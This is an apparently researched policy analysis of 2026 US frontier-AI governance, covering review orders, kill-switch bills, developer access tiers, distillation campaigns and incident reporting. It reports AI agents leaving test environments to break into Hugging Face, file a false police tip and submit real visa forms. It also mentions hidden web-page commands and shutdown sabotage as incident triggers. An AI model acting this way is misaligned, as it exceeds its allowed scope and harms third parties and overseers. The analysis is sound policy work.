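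The wait lasted only 12 days, but the agencies' framework was not due until August, so OpenAI had no published test to pass and no date when the restriction would end. Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as government-vetted and PYMNTS as government-approved. OpenAI still chose its own customers if it only shared a list, but not if each name needed approval.

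### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release. The argument is that the review is voluntary on paper, but companies comply because refusing a request carries a credible threat, so in practice they need the government's approval to launch.

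The review is voluntary on paper, so a company that releases a model without it commits no offence. The president had little choice but to make it voluntary. Just Security points out that the order invokes no particular statute, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without one.

The evidence of a threat is less direct than the critics suggest. When Commerce acted against Fable 5, it was not because Anthropic had stayed out of a review. By one account, the government had tested the model and approved its launch. No company is publicly known to have suffered for declining to take part. The account most favourable to the administration supports the critics better. If, as David Sacks said, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and it refused, refusing a request led to a shutdown.

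The threat of a shutdown can persuade a developer to wait for review even if a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day (an invented figure), so a 12-day wait would cost its developer $240 million. If refusing to wait risked only an 18-day shutdown, costing $360 million in revenue, the developer would do better to refuse unless it thought the chance of a shutdown was above 67%. But a shutdown can also drive away customers and bring a risk of prosecution. If the total loss came to $2 billion, the developer would do better to wait if it thought the chance was above 12%.

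Companies may also comply because they like the arrangement. Just Security argues that the leading developers gain privileged access, borrow the government's authority and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Altman has called for closer work with official safety institutes as models improve, but his "bad news" post suggests that his company didn't want to wait. Because participation is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether another developer has refused. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that such refusals could leave gaps in what the government sees.

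Administration spokeswoman Liz Huston describes the order as "a common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The administration can point out that Trump cut the review period by two thirds, that the order disclaims licensing and that the public got GPT-5.6 in under two weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

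The critics still have the better argument about a handful of American companies with closed models. These companies have seen Commerce switch off a competitor's product within hours, and they can't know what would lead it to do so again. But "licensing" doesn't describe the position of open-weight developers well, since they can apparently publish without asking. The term also overstates the government's legal authority. Under a licensing law, releasing a model without approval would itself be illegal, whereas now Commerce would have to find some other power to stop the release.

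### What secret criteria do to enforcement

Developers can't plan for the framework's standard because they haven't seen it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts the framework with export controls, which have long published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. A company can check its product against a published threshold before spending money on it. The order allows "up to thirty days" for the AI review, but De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it expires.

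The Foundation for American Innovation post claimed that even the administration didn't know what safeguards would satisfy it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based". Both criticisms date from around the GPT-5.6 launch, before the framework existed. The companies at the August briefing may now know more, but others don't. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Another objection, from a comment reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, is that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the engineer best able to fix a problem might not be allowed to know what it is.

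Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because if they were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. De Mooy accepts this, but wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, a time limit after which a model can be released by default, and the number of models it reviews each year. Publishing this information would not reveal any test questions. The administration has instead reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing office to stop publishing its assessments.

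Secrecy also leaves a court with little to review. Judges normally examine an agency's final decision, its reasons and the evidence it had. An official who calls a company and asks it to wait may leave none of these, and the company's agreement makes coercion harder to prove later. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A company could still sue under a statute or the Constitution, particularly over a formal order like the one Anthropic received, but by then its model would be offline.

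Outsiders also can't rule out favouritism. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access, chosen by criteria that nobody has published. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which one political party gets a powerful new model before an election while the other has to wait. Officials may have sound security reasons for every name on the list, but they can't show this while the reasons are secret.

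Vague rules may make cautious companies more obedient for a while, since they will ask before doing anything that might cause trouble. But a company that thinks approval depends on its relations with the White House has more reason to hire lobbyists than to improve its safeguards. It also has less reason to report a flaw that might delay its launch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In late July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give officials explicit power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down its own model and use it when ordered. The government would not have direct control over the shutdown.

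The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power at market cloud prices. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. That amount would double if cloud prices halved. The bill applies only if the operator also offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

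The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm and include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend.

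The order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the bill treats the request as denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for the order.

It is unclear whether this power would have covered Fable 5. The reported problem was a person tricking the model's safeguards, with no known deaths or damage, and the triggers that don't require harm mostly concern a system acting against its developer's wishes. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, so a developer in the same position could claim the exclusion. The secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as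 taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed that incident, which may explain why its terms fit the incident poorly.

A developer has 15 days to tell the secretary about an incident, so an emergency order that could take effect the same day might come two weeks late. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and stay in business. But the secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied a resulting court order would be in contempt.

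Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the bill quickly enough to stop a real attack. He also says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might do only the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed seems right for an attack that lasts minutes, but it is weaker when a system keeps causing harm for days, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

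### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurred if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The secretary could also restrict a model that a company was still developing or used only internally, according to PolicyRisk.

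The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the developer could seek a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

| | Review under Order 14409 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
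| Who can stop a model | Nobody, under the order itself | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| On what evidence | No published standard | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| For how long | Up to 30 days of government access; nothing on public release | No fixed limit | About 45 days at first, then up to 90, renewable |
| Appeal | None | Secretary, then appeals court | Hearing, then district and appeals courts |
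| Maximum fine | None | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, a provisional order followed by a final one could last about four and a half months in total. That is a long time for a model that competitors may overtake within the year, but the government would at least have to decide whether to renew.

The bill also bars federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This provision looks like a direct response to the June order. But it might not have prevented that order, because Commerce relied on military intelligence and emerging technology rather than catastrophic risk, and a future secretary could do the same.

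According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, including unauthorised access to a model's weights. California's law requires a report of such access only after injury or catastrophe. But the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from creating new duties on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

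Anthropic has proposed a bill with thresholds for harm, incident reports within 72 hours and a decision by a federal judge. New York and Illinois already set the same 72-hour deadline, which is a fifth of the time the AI Kill Switch Act allows. A judge would protect a developer from a political order better than a hearing inside the department that issued it, and could still act quickly, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The government would have to present evidence, though, and Anthropic complained that it received only a verbal account in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but so would any developer that might receive a similar letter.

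Neither House bill had left committee as of the latest records, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* from August and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) from September. In the Senate, John Kennedy tried on September 16 to rush through a bill requiring a kill switch that only the companies would control. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws.

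### Constitutional and legal limits

A new statute would solve the problem of authority, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. If a model's code or answers count as speech, a law that requires permission before release is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats machine speech and expressive software as unsettled legal questions. The government can argue that it is regulating what a program does, such as breaking into a computer, and not what anyone says.

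If the First Amendment applies, a licensing scheme needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government, according to the same paper. Similar safeguards go back to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. The present review would have trouble meeting any of these requirements, though officials would reply that a voluntary request restrains nobody. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting them, since the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a short deadline but counts the secretary's silence as a refusal, and it doesn't assign the burden of proof. Both bills are easier to defend than a general licence because they let officials act against a particular danger and let developers release other models without permission.

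An agency that tried to require a licence under existing law would face a different obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, it needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. *Governing AI R&D* concludes that Congress would have to grant the authority. Courts often give the government more latitude on national security, which is probably Commerce's best hope of winning in court if it again treats access to a model as an export. To have a court settle the question, a company would have to release a model against the government's wishes or defy an order, and few companies will risk losing customers to do that.

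## Access limits run by developers, and the limit set by open weights

A company has to carry out any limit on who may use its model, whatever courts and legislators decide about the government's powers. The Commerce Department's June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to identify them. The AI Kill Switch Act would likewise leave the shutdown to the developer. Developers, rather than governments, wrote most of the limits in force today, and their software applies them to each request.

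### Anthropic's two versions of one model

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. It limited access to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own software first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. It estimated that a major attack on the code of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people in each case.

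When Fable 5, the version for the general public, launched in June, it passed risky requests to weaker models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, still does this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and tasks such as writing exploits.

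Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But business customers can use Mythos without joining the cybersecurity programme, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This is a reasonable compromise if customers can't make the product do anything else.

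### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from some models but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. Only Red users get fewer refusals from Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved internet addresses. Even approved customers can encounter blocks.

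An individual applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies apply separately, describing their planned work and declaring that the description is true. OpenAI forbids them to share their login credentials and may suspend them without a refund. It says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

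### What a developer can learn about its users

Vetting an organisation reveals little about the individuals who use its account. When OpenAI began verifying organisations in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check did not cover individual users. OpenAI tries to fill this gap in its terms for cyber customers by making each customer responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. That responsibility should worry a bank much more than it worries a shell company.

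Identity documents tie an account to a name, and a hardware key prevents someone from logging in with only a stolen password. Neither prevents an approved person from using the model on somebody else's behalf.

Rules about foreign users can turn on several different facts, and each needs its own evidence:

| Fact | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Passport | Where the person lives; whether they have a second passport |
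| Residence | Residence permit, tax record | Nationality; whether the person has since moved |
| Location | Internet address | Who the person is; whether a relay hides where they are |
| Company ownership | Company register, owners' declarations | Who stands behind a shell company |

A Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto and works for a Canadian company could use Claude on a business trip to Brazil. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but those restrictions depend on location and ownership. The June order would have shut her out because it was based on nationality. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to ask for photo ID from permitted countries. If the list included Canada but not China, she could pass the check with her Ontario driving licence but not with her Chinese passport.

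Ownership may be the hardest of these facts to establish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, set up a company that resold access to American models and had no visible link to MiniMax.

Developers also monitor what people ask, which they can do without knowing who is asking. However, a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask the same question. Anthropic concludes that a filter in such fields cannot both allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its filters did limit the help one researcher abroad got with work on dangerous flu strains. That researcher used only two of its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the models' help to be mainly clerical.

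A user can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, so a developer has to keep records to notice the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days. Some cybersecurity customers already have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing, and they can keep them until a new system can run the checks on their own servers. Such exceptions can be abused, and Anthropic found a platform that used a no-storage service to hide the requests of researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

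### False accounts and a leak through a supplier

The largest documented failures involve distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven developers of further campaigns, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Its figures for five of the seven add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. However, the periods differ, and some of the exchanges served other purposes, such as answering the developers' own customers.

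Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Such accounts stand out because an ordinary user might ask only a few dozen questions a day. Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts to keep each one to 50 exchanges a day. That may be achievable, since some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of false accounts, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, quoted in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report. Klein added that stopping them completely is very hard, but slowing them down is worth the effort.

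These attributions are Anthropic's, and four of the companies it has accused did not answer CNBC's questions. American officials have since made similar accusations. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's September list. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the campaigns also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies presumably relied in part on the developers' data, so their accusations are not fully independent confirmation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither set of accusations measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

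Restricted models did better against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. A developer that protects its own model can therefore divert distillation attempts to competitors with weaker safeguards.

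Distillation could weaken the split between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's research suggests that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a model distilled from Fable on permitted topics might also gain some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

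In the best-known failure of Mythos's own access limits, a small group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April, within days of its limited release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). If the report is right, stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented the breach.

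Each new partner also adds a possible leak. Suppose every organisation with access has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in (an invented figure). With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 18% (1 − 0.999^200). With 2,000, it is 86%. A leak is far less serious than theft of the weights, because a developer can close a leaked account once it notices. But a growing programme will need better monitoring as well as more vetting.

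### Costs to honest users

Customers lose some privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic's 30-day storage period matches the 30 days in Trump's order on advanced AI, and suggests that safety monitoring is now close to possible government access. The match is weak evidence of this, because the order lets officials examine models, not customers' conversations. Still, a court can demand records that a company has kept, and those records can be very revealing. For example, Anthropic found live login details for a Russian government database in requests that DeepSeek had forwarded to Claude, probably without its customers' knowledge.

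Legitimate researchers lose access too. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check. After a technical fault, OpenAI removed some people's Blue access, then apologised and invited them to reapply without promising approval. Anthropic banned a researcher who said they aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants from venoms. The company feared that the same work could produce toxic agents, but it banned the account because the researcher was in an unsupported country, and that rule would also have excluded a harmless project.

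Filters also block people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 and is just as well protected. If both claims are true and people's requests did not change much between versions, more than half of what Fable 5.1 blocked was harmless.

The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their models' answers to counter malicious distillation, MeriTalk reported. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would then get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a blocked user at least knows about the block. Fable 5 drew complaints at its launch for giving degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

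A hosted model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable did in June. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American control over access has made it much less certain who will get the best models, and has raised the question of whether other countries can rely on them. A hospital in India that builds software on a hosted model needs a plan for losing access, and an open-weight model is the obvious backup.

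### Why the limits end at open weights

Every control described so far works only if users must send their requests to the developer or its cloud partner. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has no account to close and no record to check. The licence may forbid misuse, but the developer can't see who violates it or who trains away the model's refusals. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have.

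The abilities of closed models can also spread to open ones through distillation. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi of distilling Claude, and all three have published the weights of many of their models. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled copy. If the developer publishes that copy, anyone with enough chips can use abilities that were once limited to users who had passed an identity check. An American ban on publishing weights would apply to Meta but not to Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

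Open models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months, according to a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks for two leading open models. Counting from the limited release of Mythos Preview in early April, a gap of that length would have ended between August and November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and said they might release them without safeguards.

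These estimates may understate the lead, because a model trained to imitate another can score well on familiar tests but do worse on a messy real network. The lead could also change if developers get better at stopping distillation or if Chinese companies get more chips. Even so, people responsible for power grids can't safely assume they have more than a few months.

### What defenders can do with a few months

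An access limit gives organisations time to prepare, but some get much less than others. Those that joined Glasswing at the start of June had already missed eight weeks. If the lead lasted four months, they had only about two months left. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by the start of June. Admitting more of them sooner would give them more time to prepare, but it would also create more opportunities for leaks.

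By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. To clear 10,000 flaws in four months, engineers would have to repair more than 80 a day. Users then have to install the repairs quickly, because attackers can study a published repair to learn what was wrong. Anthropic's September report describes criminals racing to exploit flaws that users have not yet patched.

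Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers some evidence that the effort works. According to Help Net Security, one of its engineers said that each round of work with Claude models during 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Defenders therefore need early access to each new generation of models, not just one, and enough staff to act on what the models find.

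Restricting the strongest models also doesn't prevent attacks that weaker ones can already support. Apart from one distillation case, every abuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. One group of criminals got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Old software and stolen passwords still need attention regardless of who has access to Mythos.

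Four months is plenty of time to repair a browser that updates itself, but it may be far too little for a water company whose control system can go offline only once a year. The company should disconnect that system from the internet, or at least put a closely monitored barrier in front of it, before an open model can find the same flaws.

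## Incident reporting after AI agents broke into real systems

Access limits control what people do with a model, but in 2026 developers also had to account for what their models did without instruction. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of their test environments and reached live websites. The US government began demanding reports of such incidents before it had decided who would receive them or what would happen to a company that did not report.

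### Who found out, and when

In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, between July 11 and 13. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, a research group that examined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Even with so many agents involved, OpenAI did not determine until July 20, four days later, that they were probably its own, according to the technical report it published in August.

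In July, the news prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts of its own tests, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It started with cybersecurity tests and later added ordinary ones in which a model had internet access. In late September it found that its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and 20 visa applications to the State Department.

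The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved homicide and used the page's form to claim it had seen someone matching the description. A spam filter caught the message. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, and that Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police would meet California's reporting deadline but not New York's, if either law covered an incident this minor.

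A deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to speed up this report, because 72 of the 81 days had passed before Anthropic noticed anything. To shorten that part of the delay, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents.

In the visa case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). All 20 applications were incomplete, so the State Department never processed them. Anthropic told the department on October 8 and the White House's new AI task force on October 9, roughly two weeks after finding the applications.

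It is less clear how long the applications went unnoticed. Hoefer dates them to May and August, and MeriTalk (2026) places them between May and August 2026. But PJ Media, a conservative news site, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025. If that date is right, Anthropic took more than a year to find those 19.

Anthropic at least found these cases itself. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The research group Transluce detected a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

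Even a voluntary report can omit basic details. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, according to Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026), and it withheld the names of the organisations at the request of some of them. Withholding such details is reasonable while a website still has an unfixed flaw, but it means only the government can check whether the report is complete.

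### From a voluntary accord to "not optional"

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an order Trump signed the same day requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal regulatory system, as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* points out. The signers' agreement to meet regularly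 to set standards may also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn of antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

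Five days later, Anthropic told the Force about its incidents. The Force responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. But it named no penalty for failing to comply and no law that created the duty.

The Force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, because each of its leaders has only the powers that Congress gave his own agency. The administration could have looked for a legal basis in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden's officials used for their compute survey, but there is no public sign that it did. On October 17, Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk, he also used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting,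 which suggests that its demand the previous week had not already made reporting mandatory.

The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15. It discussed no new laws or rules but assigned Michael to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

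Companies still have reasons to do what the Force asks. The FTC is already investigating several of them, and Commerce switched off Anthropic's models in June. The October demand therefore relies on the threat of government action, as did the promises described earlier. That may well be enough for six prominent companies that meet White House officials regularly. A smaller developer that never signed the accord has much less to fear from a demand not backed by law.

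### What counts as an incident

A reporting duty must also define what to report. On October 16, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government guidance on reducing the risks of such agents.

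The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding commands in a web page it reads, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore not have been a control incident, although Michael's reporting system is supposed to cover jailbreaks too.

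The definition leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, but a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant". Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had told the model to perform example tasks on whatever pages it found, and the model may have treated the tip as one of them.

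The agencies also invite reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. This makes the exact meaning of "significant" matter less, because a company can report a minor event without admitting to a serious one. Near-miss reports can also show which controls repeatedly come close to failing.

Other practices would make incidents easier to detect. Companies should give agents access only to what they need, send their internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and keep logs that nobody can alter without being detected. After an incident, they should reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. An inspector could use these logs to check a company's account of an incident, but the practices don't require companies to keep them.

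### Punishing incidents or encouraging reports

Heavy penalties for an incident can discourage the company that caused it from reporting it. In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks into another firm's network, and only the agent's developer knows. Reporting the break-in would cost the developer $50 million in fines and claims. Staying silent would cost it $100 million if someone found out, and it puts the chance of that at 30%. The expected cost of silence is therefore $30 million, so the developer doesn't report the break-in.

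Officials could offer leniency that cuts the developer's cost for a reported break-in to $10 million. The developer would then report break-ins but have less reason to prevent them. Suppose better containment would cost $4 million and lower the chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%. Without leniency, a break-in costs the developer $30 million, so containment saves it $4.5 million on average (0.15 × $30 million) and is worth buying. With leniency, containment saves only $1.5 million on average, which is less than it costs.

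A smaller discount could avoid this problem. If a reported break-in cost $28 million, the developer would still report, and containment would still save slightly more than it cost. But no official could know the figures precisely enough to set that discount. Raising the chance of detection is more reliable. If that chance were 60%, staying silent would cost $60 million on average, and the developer would report without any discount. Tamper-resistant logs, outside auditors and researchers such as Transluce help to raise the chance of detection.

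The threat of punishment may also be weaker than officials suggest. Speaking about hacks of government and private websites, Clayton told AI companies that "if your product does that, you are responsible". But experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a developer can say that it never intended its agent to leave the test. A victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused real damage.

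### Who would benefit from the November relief

On November 12 the Force advised federal agencies to ease penalties for cybersecurity incidents. Reports disagree about which companies would benefit. Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News, reported that officials wanted AI companies to disclose serious incidents and suggested limiting liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. Bloomberg called this a shift from the Force's October warning. A Reuters story carried by CNA described options to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

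Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for the victims of attacks, and quotes a statement about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That wording fits a bank hacked by an AI system much better than it fits the system's developer, so the task force probably had victims mainly in mind.

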